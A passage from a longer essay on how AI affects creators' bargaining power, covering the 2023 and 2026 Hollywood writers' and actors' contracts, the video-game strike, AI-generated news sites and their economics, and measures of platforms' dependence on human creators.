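Suppose 40 million dollars of a studio's weekly revenue depends on new shows. In the first weeks of a strike, the studio keeps 30 million of this by releasing shows it has already finished and another 6 million by releasing foreign shows. It also saves 5 million on production, so it is 1 million a week better off than before the strike. Six months later it has run out of finished shows and is 29 million a week worse off. If AI-made shows could bring in 20 million a week, that loss would be only 9 million. Strikers usually hope to hold out until a studio runs out of finished shows, but a studio that can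 generate new ones would not run out.

Studios' forecasts for 2023 show both stages. In July, Netflix raised its forecast of free cash flow from $3.5 billion to at least $5 billion, partly because the strikes had cut production. Warner Bros. Discovery also raised its cash forecast, but in September it warned that the strikes would reduce its earnings by $300 million to $500 million.

### The writers' strike of 2023

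The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, bargains with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the big studios and streaming services. When talks failed, the WGA (2023) published both sides' positions, valuing its own demands at $429 million a year and the studios' offer at $86 million. On AI, the studios offered an annual meeting about technology, while the union wanted to stop them from using AI to write or rewrite scripts, basing scripts on AI-generated material, and training AI on its members' work.

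In AMPTP's *Read the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producer Positions* (2023), the studios argued that AI raised hard questions that needed more discussion, that writers wanted to use it themselves, and that the existing contract already defined a writer as a person. That definition kept software out of the credits, but a studio might still have generated a first draft with AI and paid a writer the lower fee for a rewrite.

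Writers stopped work on 2 May, and late-night comedy shows went off the air almost at once. According to WGA's *Negotiations Update 9/8/23* (2023), the studios made only one new proposal in the first 130 days, on 11 August. ABC News' *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios* (2023) reports that the proposal included pay rises totalling 13 per cent over three years and a promise that writers would not be "disadvantaged" if AI wrote part of a script. The union rejected it. The two sides reached a tentative agreement on 24 September, and the strike ended three days later, after 148 days.

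The final pay rises also came to about 13 per cent, so in the last six weeks of the strike writers seem to have gained more on other matters, such as staffing and a bonus for widely watched streaming shows. The union valued the whole contract at $233 million a year, about 43 per cent of the way from the studios' first offer to the union's demands.

That difference was $343 million a year for all the companies together, about as much as Warner Bros. Discovery alone expected to lose from the two Hollywood strikes. The studios had other reasons to resist, since they would have had to pay every year and the actors would have asked for similar terms. The WGA estimated in *Negotiations Update 8/24/23* (2023) that its demands would cost Disney less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue and Netflix about 0.2 per cent. These are the union's own estimates, and revenue is much larger than profit, but they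 suggest the studios could afford to settle.

*What the 2023 Hollywood Writers' Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces the contract's AI clauses. The two sides agreed that AI isn't a writer and that its output isn't "literary material", the contract's term for what writers produce. A company has to tell a writer if it gives her AI-generated material. It also can't give her an AI-generated screenplay and pay her only for a rewrite, as WGAE's *Artificial Intelligence* explains. If a new script costs $100,000 and a rewrite $40,000, an AI draft would save the studio $60,000 in fees without this rule. With the rule, the studio saves no fees, though it may still save time.

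According to Written By, the union's magazine, companies also can't force writers to use a program such as ChatGPT. But the union didn't get its ban on AI training, and only reserved the right to argue that existing contracts or laws forbid such training. Studios can still use AI, as Vice emphasises in the title of *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes Studios Can Use AI*. For example, a studio can generate a hundred plots and hire someone to develop the best one.

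The minimum number of writers per series does more than any AI clause to keep writers from being replaced. In May the studios had refused to promise such a minimum, which they called a hiring quota. The final contract set minimums for many series, with an exception for shows on which one person writes every episode. A studio can't count AI towards the minimum because AI isn't a writer.

In June 2023, Hollywood's directors agreed, without striking, to a contract that required studios to assign directors' duties to a person. Studios may have been more willing to concede this because the writers were already on strike, so the deal doesn't show that the writers could have got their terms without striking. But it does suggest that the studios didn't think they needed to replace directors with AI soon.

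### The actors' strike and digital replicas

SAG-AFTRA, the main union for American screen actors, struck from 14 July to 9 November 2023. The strikers stopped production and also refused to promote the studios' stockpile of finished films, which reduced its value. *Dune: Part Two* was ready for release that November, but the studio delayed it until the following March.

The actors' main concern about AI was the *digital replica*, a computer-generated copy of a performer's voice or likeness. In *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA accused the studios of wanting to scan background actors, pay them for half a day, and use their likenesses for any purpose forever without their consent. The studios denied this and said their proposal limited use to the film for which the actor had been hired.

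SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement*, the contract that ended the strike, requires studios to get a performer's consent to create a replica and to use it in new scenes. For new scenes, the studio must also give a reasonably specific description of how it will use the replica. Using it in an unrelated film requires separate consent, which the studio can't obtain when it first hires the performer.

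Studios have to pay for the work a digital replica replaces. If an actor works for one day and her replica appears in scenes that would have taken her another four, she gets five days' pay. But the studio estimates those four days, and it owes nothing extra if the work would have fitted into a period it had already paid for. It also doesn't need consent for scenes that remain substantially as the actor performed them or the writer scripted them.

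The contract also covered *synthetic performers*, computer-generated characters that look like real people but aren't recognisable as anyone in particular and have no human actor or voice behind them. A studio that wanted to use one in a human role had to notify the union and bargain over payment, "if any". The union couldn't veto the character, and an arbitrator could award only money. Studios also remained free to generate non-human characters and to use digital doubles for stunts too dangerous for a person. Erik Passoja, an actor who spoke to LAist, was particularly worried about colleagues who played non-human characters or performed stunts.

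SAG-AFTRA's members approved their contract with 78.33 per cent of the vote, according to Mammoth Times. The writers had approved theirs with 99 per cent. The actors' union had asked for an 11 per cent raise in the first year, and the studios had offered 5 per cent. After a 118-day strike, the actors got 7 per cent, a third of the way from the offer to the demand.

### The video-game strike and Darth Vader

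SAG-AFTRA's video-game performers went on strike on 26 July 2024. By then they and the companies had agreed on nearly everything except AI. The union said the companies' offer excluded many movement performers, whose recorded motions animate characters, because nobody could recognise them in the finished game. The companies said their offer required consent and fair pay for everyone working under the contract.

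The video-game actors' strike lasted 320 days, almost three times as long as the screen actors' strike. A company loses little in a week without voice recording, because a game can take years to make and requires actors for only a small part of that time. The strike also didn't apply to many games already in production before the autumn of 2023. Activision recast roles in *Call of Duty: Black Ops 6*, and some characters in updates to *Destiny 2* spoke only in subtitles.

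None of these substitutes required AI. SAG-AFTRA's previous video-game strike, in 2016–17, lasted 340 days, long before software could imitate actors convincingly. The length of the second strike is therefore poor evidence that AI had weakened the performers.

The dispute over Darth Vader shows more directly what AI could do. In May 2025 Epic Games added to its game *Fortnite* a version of the *Star Wars* villain that could talk with players. With his family's consent, it used an AI copy of the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died the previous September. SAG-AFTRA filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American labour law, alleging that Epic's subsidiary Llama Productions had replaced union members' work without notifying the union or bargaining with it.

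The union accepted that a performer's estate could license his voice. It was defending actors who had imitated Jones in earlier games and whose work the AI voice might replace. A rule requiring consent would not have protected them, because the voice wasn't theirs. Epic could reasonably answer that no actor could talk live to millions of players. But the same technology could read a fixed script, which is work actors had previously done.

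The strike ended on 11 June 2025, and members approved the new contract by 95 per cent. The contract requires companies to get consent for replicas and disclose their use, and it allows performers to suspend their consent during a strike. Performers also got an immediate pay rise of just over 15 per cent.

Unions can sometimes get terms like these without striking. While the game performers were on strike, SAG-AFTRA agreed to a new contract for actors in commercials, who had not stopped work. DLA Piper (2025) reports that advertisers normally have to give a performer 48 hours' notice before creating or using a replica. The film contract requires the same notice before a performer comes in to make one.

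### New contracts without strikes in 2026

The Hollywood contracts expired in 2026, and this time both unions settled without striking. The writers reached a deal in April after less than a month of talks (Ulaby, *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union*, 2026), and members approved it by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). SAG-AFTRA's talks, which the Associated Press described as "drama-free", ran from 9 February to 15 March, paused while the studios negotiated with the writers, and ended in an agreement on 2 May (AMPTP, *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review*, 2026).

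The writers kept all of their 2023 protections. According to the WGA summary, the contract adds one new duty: companies must notify the union if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask for a discussion, including about payment, but the companies don't have to agree to pay anything. Health insurance was a bigger issue. Companies promised $280 million in new contributions over four years, and writers accepted higher premiums and stricter rules on who qualifies.

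SAG-AFTRA's members wanted more protections against synthetic performers, especially after a production company promoted a computer-generated "actress" called Tilly Norwood in 2025. One idea was a "Tilly Tax", which would charge studios what a human would have earned for each synthetic performer and put the money into a fund. Two studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*) that the tax was a nonstarter because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

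The studios declared that they don't intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) explains that this value is judged against what a digital replica could do, as well as against a human performer. Including replicas makes the test stricter, because a studio that wants a character to survive an explosion can usually use a replica of a real actor, who has to consent. But TheWrap found that the two sides hadn't defined "significant additional value", so how strict the test is will depend on arbitrators.

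Damages for breaking the rules can now exceed what a human performer would have earned. Otherwise, a studio might gain by breaking them. If an actor would cost $20,000 and a synthetic performer $2,000, and the union has an even chance of winning its case, damages of $20,000 would bring the studio's average cost of using the synthetic performer to $12,000. Damages of $60,000 would raise it to $32,000, making the actor cheaper.

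Other changes closed gaps in the 2023 contract. Studios can no longer avoid the replica rules by building a copy of an actor from ordinary footage instead of a scan. For films that start shooting in July 2027 or later, they will need the actor's consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica, which the 2023 contract did not require.

The new contract also bars studios from using a performer's replica during a strike if she could refuse the work and the use requires her consent. This protects actors' leverage, because a studio could otherwise use a striking actor's likeness to help it outlast her. The protection may be weakest when actors most need it, in a strike over a new contract, because the old contract has expired by then. American labour law generally keeps the old terms in force only until talks reach a deadlock, when an employer can impose its final offer.

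*SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that members ratified the deal with 91.4 per cent in favour on a turnout of 19.3 per cent. It also reports that some in the union thought the terms would do little to constrain studios, and that others opposed a four-year contract while AI was changing so fast. The union can bargain and go to arbitration over synthetic performers, but it can't strike over them until 2030.

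### Stopping replacement or charging for it

Some of these clauses stop a studio from replacing people. Others only make replacement more expensive, and a cost that deters studios today may not deter them when AI is cheaper or better.

| Clause | Effect on replacement |
|---|---|
| Minimum number of writers on many series | Prevents it up to that number |
| No replicas in place of the background actors a studio must hire on union terms | Prevents it up to that number |
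| Consent for digital replicas | Lets each performer refuse, but doesn't protect others in the trade |
| Pay for the days a replica replaces | Removes much of the saving on wages |
| Full fee for scripts based on AI drafts | Removes the saving on the writer's fee |
| "Significant additional value" for synthetic performers | May prevent it, depending on arbitrators |
| Notice of licences to train AI | Gives the union information and a meeting |

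The consent rule protects famous actors more than others. A studio that wants a star's replica has to persuade the star, whereas a little-known actor who objects to being scanned may lose the part to somebody who doesn't. The 2026 contract requires studios to have a business reason for asking, but they don't automatically have to tell the actor what it is.

Pay rules can also fail to deter a studio that uses AI for reasons other than wages. With a digital replica, the studio can complete a scene when an actor is ill or add one after the actor has moved on to another job. It might gladly pay the actor's full daily rate to do so. The actor would lose no income, but the make-up artists and camera crew would lose a day's work, and the actors' contract doesn't compensate them.

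Most of these rights belong to creators, not the audience. A studio has to tell a writer that a draft came from AI and notify the actors' union about a synthetic performer, but the contracts don't require it to tell viewers. People who want to know what they are watching, like the music listeners in Deezer's survey, benefit only indirectly. The staffing minimum probably helps viewers most, if they prefer shows with several human writers.

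### Binding studios before they can replace anyone

These disputes may show that creators can secure protection while an institution still needs them. In 2023 the studios first offered writers an annual meeting, then accepted binding rules. Three years later they kept those rules and accepted more, although AI had become much more capable. If creators' leverage had fallen as fast as AI improved, the studios would presumably have tried to remove the 2023 terms.

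Promises about the future may also be easiest to win early. A studio with no plans to use synthetic actors gives up little by restricting them, while actors who fear for their careers value the restriction highly. But the studios have usually refused to write detailed rules for technology they aren't yet using, and they rejected the Tilly Tax for this reason. If the studios wait until synthetic actors are common, SAG-AFTRA will have less leverage when it bargains over them.

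The peaceful talks of 2026 may also reflect caution on both sides that had little to do with AI. The studios badly wanted to avoid another year like 2023, and made longer contracts their priority. That is a sign of creators' leverage, because an employer that could easily withstand a strike wouldn't try so hard to prevent one. Meanwhile, the WGA counted 42 per cent fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the one before, as studios cut back after years of heavy spending on streaming and the strikes delayed production. Many writers could hardly afford another strike, and their health fund was running short of money.

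The contracts may give creators only limited leverage, because they cover only the companies that sign them, and only for a few years. The 2023 actors' contract names the producers it binds, so a start-up that has never signed can fill an entire series with synthetic actors. If viewers like the result, the studios will lose business to the start-up and demand looser terms in 2030.

When an AMPTP company makes a micro-drama, a serial shot vertically for phones in very short episodes, many of the normal terms don't apply and performers have to negotiate their own rates. Once such a company makes them on more than an experimental basis, the union can ask for talks. If the talks fail, it may publish recommendations for performers who negotiate on their own.

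SAG-AFTRA extends its coverage by forbidding members to work for producers that haven't signed its contracts, so anyone who wants a well-known actor has to accept union terms. Like strikes, this rule works only while producers need human actors. A company that could attract an audience without them would have no reason to sign.

Laws can last longer than contracts and cover more people. A 2024 California law, passed with SAG-AFTRA's support, makes a contract clause unenforceable if it lets a company use a performer's digital replica in place of her own work, doesn't describe the uses reasonably specifically, and was signed without a lawyer or union negotiating for her. The law protects people outside the union and doesn't lapse in 2030, but it doesn't stop a company from using a synthetic actor who resembles nobody.

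On present evidence, the first reading seems closer to the truth for replicas and the second for synthetic performers. A replica of a famous actor is valuable because it looks like her, so studios will still need her permission. They need nobody's permission to use a synthetic extra or a generated plot. Their promises to the union restrain them for now, but they will be free to renegotiate those promises, and by then a strike may cost them much less.

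### Creators who have no contract

Most musicians and online video makers can't bargain like this because they are usually independent businesses in law, not employees. American competition law lets employees form a union and negotiate wages together, but independent sellers who agree to hold out for a higher price may be breaking it. Musicians who jointly refused to join Spotify's Discovery Mode until the company raised their royalties would therefore face a legal risk as well as the difficulty of organising. The proposed Protect Working Musicians Act would create an exemption for small musicians, but Congress hasn't passed it.

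SAG-AFTRA's 2024 agreement with the major record labels requires consent and payment before a label releases a recording that uses a digital replica of a singer's voice. Another of its agreements covers influencers who make sponsored posts for advertisers. Neither agreement binds the streaming services or video platforms, which decide what to recommend and how much to pay. In Germany, a group of video makers called the YouTubers Union joined with the metalworkers' union IG Metall in 2019 to demand clearer rules on demonetisation, but YouTube didn't accept it as a bargaining partner.

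A big record company can withdraw its whole catalogue from a platform, as Universal did from TikTok in 2024. Its musicians benefit only if the company shares their goals.

Even a well-organised strike by video makers would start from a weaker position than the screen actors had. If they all stopped uploading for a month, viewers could still watch a huge number of existing videos, and the platform would keep earning from the adverts. The strikers would also keep earning from their old videos, so they could hold out for longer than an actor with no wages. They could put more pressure on the platform by taking those videos down, but then they would lose that income.

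## News sites that publish without reporters

Thousands of news sites now employ no reporters and therefore can't face a reporters' strike. Most make their money from visitors, so they are the closest existing example of media with an audience and almost no creators. They are often called *content farms*, a name that first referred to sites full of cheap articles written by people.

### How to build one

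In June 2024 a reporter at 404 Media, a technology news site owned by its journalists, tried to replace himself and his three co-founders with software. He hired a freelancer in Turkey through Fiverr, an online marketplace for small jobs, and two days later he had a working site called Prototype.Press.

He asked for "hard news" about technology and named two sites he liked. A plug-in then checked 404 Media, *Wired*, *Forbes*, CNET and The Verge for new articles, used ChatGPT to rewrite them, and published the results with the original pictures. The site published 53 articles in one day, while 404 Media's four journalists publish at most six a day.

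Commercial operators choose subjects more carefully. Jean-Marc Manach, a French investigative journalist who has tracked these sites since early 2024, found that most of their founders specialise in search engine optimisation, which means getting pages to rank highly on Google. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that they first targeted Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles on Android phones and in Google's app. Manach saw 500 articles a day under a single byline, including several versions of the same story, which gave the story more chances to appear in Discover.

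News sites without reporters usually earn their money from *programmatic advertising*, in which software sells the space on a page and the advertiser needn't know which site it is buying space on. Waugh (2025), in *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*, describes a second source of income, the sale of *backlinks*, or links to other sites. Google treats links to a site as a sign of its importance, so sites that want to rank higher buy them. A site that sells links hardly needs readers, but it can earn money this way only while Google counts the links.

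### Two cents an article

Prototype.Press cost $365.63 to set up, including $59.88 for a web address and a year's hosting and $42 for the plug-in. Most of the rest went to the freelancer. At 53 articles a day, the site would publish 19,345 in a year, which puts the setup cost at about 1.9 cents per article. OpenAI charges extra for the rewriting, but at mid-2024 prices one of its cheaper models could rewrite a thousand-word article for well under a cent.

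Income is harder to estimate because no reliable public figure exists for what these sites earn per page. Suppose adverts bring in $5 for every thousand page views. An article that cost 2 cents would then pay for itself after four views, while one that cost $200 to report and write would need 40,000. An operator can therefore publish thousands of articles that almost nobody reads and still profit from one that Discover recommends.

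Krug and Manach (2025), in *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA*, used a panel of 20,000 people run by the ratings company Médiamétrie to measure the French audience. They started from 251 sites that Manach had identified as wholly or partly AI-generated and that were among the thousand Discover recommended most. In October 2025 these sites reached 15.7 million people, about a quarter of the French population, and had 4.36 million page views a day. At the assumed rate, that comes to about $22,000 a day for all the sites combined.

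Manach also says that two operators made more than $2 million in three months from a single English-language site, which is also about $22,000 a day. Either the assumed rate is too low or a few sites earn far more than the others. The second explanation is at least partly true, since 87 per cent of the French sites that panel members visited had fewer than 250,000 visitors a month.

### From eHow to *Sports Illustrated*

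Demand Media, an American company founded in 2006, worked in a similar way with human writers. Its software compared what people were searching for with what advertisers would pay to appear beside the answers. Freelancers then wrote the articles for sites such as eHow, typically for about $15 each. By 2009 the company was publishing about 4,000 articles and videos a day.

Later sites had even fewer writers. Fortune (2015) reported that ViralNova, which had 24 employees, drew 100 million visitors a month and sold more than $10 million of advertising through automated networks. Its writers looked for material on sites such as Tumblr and Reddit. BuzzFeed had about twice the audience and more than 875 employees.

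Content farms chose subjects to suit search engines and social networks before AI could write the articles, so replacing writers can't have caused them to start doing this. However, writers who earned $15 an article already had little leverage.

The Associated Press, a news agency, began automating its reports on company earnings in 2014. Software turned figures from a data supplier into short stories, and the agency went from covering about 300 companies a quarter to about 3,000, most of which had been too small for its reporters to cover.

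In November 2022, the technology site CNET began publishing financial advice written by AI and checked by editors. Futurism, another technology site, reported this in January 2023 and found serious errors. One article told readers that $10,000 saved at 3 per cent interest would earn $10,300 in a year, when it would earn $300. CNET reviewed all 77 articles and corrected 41.

In November 2023 Futurism reported that *Sports Illustrated* had run product reviews under the names of invented authors with AI-generated portraits. The magazine's publisher removed the reviews and said an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. The magazine's journalists demanded an explanation through their union. CNET's staff had announced a union that May, partly over AI. These journalists could object from inside, as *Los Angeles Times* reporters did over the Staples Center magazine, but a content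 farm has no reporters to do so.

### Counting sites and articles

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, keeps the best-known count of these sites. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues list its four criteria in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*. AI must produce a substantial part of the site's content, with strong evidence that nobody significantly checks it. The site must also look as if people write it and not clearly disclose that AI does. NewsGuard had found 49 such sites in May 2023 and 614 by that December, according to La Región's *La mentira ya trabaja a tres turnos* (2026). By June 2026 it had found 3,749, in 16 languages.

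Part of this growth may come from better detection. NewsGuard's analysts first searched for phrases that chatbots often produce, then ran the text through a classifier, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*. That method finds careless operators most easily. NewsGuard's newer system uses software from Pangram Labs to flag suspicious sites, and analysts then remove the false alarms.

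Manach checks by hand how fast a site publishes, whether its authors exist and what else its owner runs. He has found more than 15,000 sites in French alone, four times NewsGuard's total for all languages. One reason is that he includes sites that are only partly AI-generated. But he attributes over three-quarters of the sites to fewer than 300 operators, some of whom run more than a hundred each, so there are far fewer organisations than sites.

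Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* counts articles instead. Graphite, a marketing agency, ran 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, through three AI detectors. It classed 49.9 per cent of those published in the first quarter of 2026 as mainly AI-generated. In Graphite's tests, each detector wrongly flagged fewer than 2 per cent of articles published before ChatGPT's release, which people had almost certainly written, and missed fewer than 5 per cent of articles that Graphite generated with three current models.

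Errors that small can't explain a result near 50 per cent. But Graphite's test articles came straight from the models, so they don't show how the detectors handle an AI draft that a person has rewritten. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that many articles now mix human and AI writing.

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) sampled web pages of every kind and found signs of AI writing in 10 per cent, and in over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Neither study is limited to news or weights pages by readership.

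For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers, published in the summer of 2025, through Pangram's detector. It labelled 5.2 per cent as AI-generated and about another 4 per cent as a mixture of human and AI writing. The share was 1.7 per cent at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 per cent at smaller ones.

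Two of the study's researchers helped to develop Pangram, the detector it used, so independent checks matter. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) audited several detectors, and Russell and colleagues cite its finding that Pangram wrongly flags 0.08 per cent of human writing. At that rate, about 150 of the roughly 17,000 articles Pangram flagged in their study would be false positives. In Graphite's test, however, Pangram wrongly flagged 1.8 per cent of older web articles, and at that rate the number would be about 3,400.

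The lower rate probably fits newspapers better, because the detector flagged only 5 of 5,029 newspaper opinion pieces from before ChatGPT. Most of the flagged articles probably involved AI, but the detector can't show whether AI drafted a mixed article or polished a reporter's draft.

### What happens when readers complain

A reader who spots a mistake in a newspaper can write to the reporter, but on a content farm the reporter may not exist. Russell and colleagues found an entirely AI-generated newspaper, the *Argonaut*, and could find no details about any of its staff. Manach has seen content-farm operators create LinkedIn profiles for invented journalists. He also says that operators often move to new web addresses when someone exposes them, so a bad reputation does them little harm.

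Complaints may even have helped one site make money. Manach says readers of the English-language site that made $2 million spent a long time on its deceptive articles because they were scrutinising them and writing complaints. In his account, Google's software counted the long visits as a sign of interest and recommended the site to more people. Only Google could confirm this.

The sites publish falsehoods. French ones have claimed that banknotes would disappear and that the government would take money from savings accounts to pay for the war in Ukraine. Even in newspapers, Russell and colleagues found invented or mistaken claims in 41 of 100 articles that the detector labelled AI-generated, compared with 5 of 100 labelled human. Prototype.Press's creator, however, found no factual errors in it, perhaps because it only paraphrased other people's reporting.

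Local news is harder to automate, because software that rewrites published articles can't go to a council meeting. Some sites that look local serve other purposes, such as promoting a political candidate. In 2024 Jack Brewster described in *The Wall Street Journal* how he paid $105 for an automated site about Ohio politics that favoured the Republican candidate for the Senate. It put praise for the candidate into sports reports and obituaries. The site needed no writers, whereas nineteenth-century parties had to pay them to produce a party paper.

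None of this measures how often the sites correct mistakes compared with small newspapers. NewsGuard's list can't show this either, because its criteria exclude any site with effective human oversight. The sites on the list would look unresponsive even if many other automated sites answered their readers promptly. A fair test would be to report similar errors to a random sample of automated sites and small newspapers and count the corrections.

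### Google and the advertising networks

According to Krug and Manach, 77 per cent of visits to the French sites came straight after a visit to Google, and people spent an average of 25 seconds on each page. Readers who dislike what they find can leave at once, and on an average day 84 per cent of the sites' visitors also went to an ordinary news site. But at the assumed advertising rate, each page a reader doesn't open costs the operator half a cent, while he would lose most of his audience if Google stopped recommending his pages.

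Google could still act on readers' behalf, because it wants people to keep using its search engine. In February 2011 it released Panda, an update that demoted low-quality pages in its rankings. A second round that April hit Demand Media's eHow. Demand Media deleted many articles and began paying for longer, better-researched ones. By the end of the year its shares had fallen to less than half their January offering price. Readers had complained about content farms for years, but the company made these changes only after Google acted.

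In March 2024 Google introduced rules against pages produced in bulk to manipulate its rankings, whether people or software wrote them. It later reported that, by its own measurement, low-quality, unoriginal content in its search results had fallen by 45 per cent. The best-documented publisher affected by the rules is Nebojša Vujinović, a Serbian DJ who filled defunct titles such as The Hairpin, once a popular blog, with AI-generated articles. He claimed to own more than 2,000 sites. In WNYC Studios' *Meet the Serbian DJ Running an AI Clickbait Business*, the journalist Kate Knibbs says she could confirm at least a few dozen.

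*AI Clickbait Kingpin Gets Punished by MediaVine and Google*, a blog post by a company that sells AI detection, says that Google has since punished his sites severely. It also cites a complaint, posted from a Reddit account that appeared to be his, that his advertising network, Mediavine, had expelled him.

Evidence about other sites' search traffic is indirect. Graphite found that people had written 86 per cent of the articles in Google's top results, according to Particle.news' *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online*. The share of new articles written by AI has stayed near half since early 2025. Graphite didn't measure traffic, but it suspects the share levelled off because publishers found that such articles did badly in search.

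The rules seem to have worked less well on Discover. Manach found that almost a fifth of the thousand news sites Discover recommended most in the summer of 2025 were AI-generated. By April 2026, he says, 23 million people in France were visiting such sites each month, though his list of sites had also grown. Google told Waugh that its systems keep the vast majority of mass-produced, low-quality content out of Discover. Even if those systems eventually catch most of the sites, they may do so too late. AJ Kohn, a search specialist, told 404 Media that the sites often work only briefly but don't need to last long to be worthwhile. Each article costs 2 cents, so an operator who loses one site can start another.

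Advertisers have less influence over these sites than over newspapers. In 2023 NewsGuard found adverts for 141 major brands on AI-generated sites, mostly placed by Google's network. A car maker that regularly advertises in a newspaper can punish it for covering a recall, but a brand may never learn that its advert appeared on a content farm. An advertising network can cut off a site's income at once, as Mediavine apparently did. Google recommends these sites and takes a share of the advertising it sells on them, so it loses a little revenue when it removes one. But it earns far more from adverts in its own search results, so it has a stronger reason to keep its users satisfied.

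Chatbots are becoming another way to reach readers, and site operators have begun writing pages for them to cite. Shortly before the November 2026 US elections, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported that ChatGPT was drawing on sites of unknown origin that posed as local news in important House races. Google's products avoided promoting them. Their operators had little to gain from satisfying local readers as long as ChatGPT repeated what the sites published.

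### Newsrooms that automate and keep their editors

Automating the writing evidently doesn't have to make a publisher careless or secretive. The Associated Press, for example, publishes stories that no reporter wrote, but it corrects them. In July 2015 an automated story reported that Netflix's shares had fallen by 71 per cent that year, when they had more than doubled. The calculation had ignored a seven-for-one share split. Advance Publications, a newspaper owner, uses AI in 81 per cent of its weather articles, by Russell and colleagues' count, and discloses this.

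It is harder to say what explains the difference between the agency and a content farm. The agency has editors, but it also has news organisations that pay for its service, a reputation built since 1846 and a licensed supply of data, all of which a content farm lacks. The comparison therefore separates the effect of automation from other factors, but it doesn't separate the effect of having journalists from the effect of having paying customers. CNET had editors too, and they let through errors that Futurism later exposed.

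A better comparison would follow one title before and after its owner replaced the journalists, with the same funding throughout. Manach told Waugh of such cases, in which former news sites had swapped their journalists for AI without telling readers. He also found that half of the journalists on some sites of a large French media group were invented. If corrections and replies to readers became rarer on those sites while the money still came from the same adverts, that would be evidence for the rentier analogy. The Hairpin is less useful for this comparison because it had closed before Vujinović took over the name.

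### Living off other people's reporting

One story on Prototype.Press, about AI-generated images in Google's search results, was a rewrite of an article the site's creator had published on 404 Media the same day. It did not name him or link to his article, but it twice referred to "the author" because ChatGPT was summarising his first-person account.

A content farm like this still depends on reporters' work to make money, but it doesn't have to bargain with them, as the illustrative platform did with its creators. If one newspaper blocks the copying software, the site can rewrite another paper's version. Reporters can't easily withhold their work either, since anything they publish for their own readers can be copied.

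Content farms could eventually destroy the reporting they copy. Suppose a local paper spends $200 on a story that would attract 50,000 page views, worth $250 at the assumed rate. If rewritten versions take 30 per cent of those views, the paper earns only $175 and loses money on the story. It stops covering the subject, and the content farms have nothing left to rewrite. NewsGuard's *Watch Out* warns that lost advertising could lead local newsrooms to make further cuts.

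The French figures suggest that this hasn't happened on a large scale. The AI-generated sites in Krug and Manach's study had 4.4 million page views a day, while ordinary news sites had 171 million, so the copies can't have taken much of the news industry's total audience. An outlet could still lose a good deal if dozens of sites copy its exclusive stories. 404 Media gets most of its income from subscribers, so it depends less on page views that a copy could take.

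## How far platforms still depend on human creators

The rentier analogy applies to music services, bookshops and video apps only if their dependence on human creators falls, and the numbers that companies publish mostly don't measure that dependence. Content farms present the same problem, because the size of a farm's staff would be a misleading measure of how much it depends on reporters.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the proportion of widely consumed content made mainly by people rather than AI. The limit to widely consumed content makes sense, since a million generated songs that nobody plays have little effect on culture. But this proportion measures how much of culture people still make, not how much platforms depend on them. A platform could carry mostly human work and still lose very little if that work disappeared.

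### Four measures of dependence

Researchers could measure AI's place on a platform in at least four ways:

- *Share of new works* is the proportion of newly added works that AI generated.
- *Share of consumption* is the proportion of plays, views or purchases that go to AI-generated works.
- *Share of revenue* is the proportion of the platform's income that those works bring in.
- *Revenue lost on withdrawal* is how much less the platform would earn if human creators took their work away.

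Suppose half the new songs on each of two music services are AI-generated, and these songs get 2 per cent of plays and 2 per cent of revenue on both. One service's subscribers are devoted to particular singers, and 90 per cent would cancel if the human-made songs disappeared. The other's subscribers want quiet music to work to, and only 10 per cent would cancel. Musicians have far more leverage over the first service, even though generated songs make up the same share of new songs, plays and revenue on both.

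The revenue a platform would lose if creators withdrew their work fits the analogy most closely, because creators can threaten to withhold it as citizens can threaten to withhold taxes. On the illustrative platform, this loss was 70 a month before AI improved and 10 afterwards. AI would therefore replace 60 of the original 70, or about 86 per cent. This proportion is the *substitutability* of the creators' work.

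The share of revenue credited to human creators is an unreliable measure of how much a platform depends on them, because it varies with the platform's accounting method. Streaming services usually divide subscription money according to plays. If a fan pays 12 dollars a month mainly for one singer, who accounts for 5 per cent of the fan's plays, the service credits that singer with about 60 cents. If the singer left and the fan cancelled as a result, the service would lose all 12 dollars.

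The loss also depends on how long the withdrawal lasts and whether it includes old work. A platform could estimate its dependence by hiding human songs from a random sample of subscribers for a few months and counting the cancellations. It would have good reason to keep the result secret, since musicians could use a high number to demand better terms. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the other three measures.

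### Deezer's uploads

Deezer has reported on AI-generated uploads since it began using its detection software in January 2025. The table combines figures from its announcements, including those in The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) and Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (2025). The last column is calculated from the other two and is approximate because Deezer rounds its figures.

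| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | Around 90,000 |

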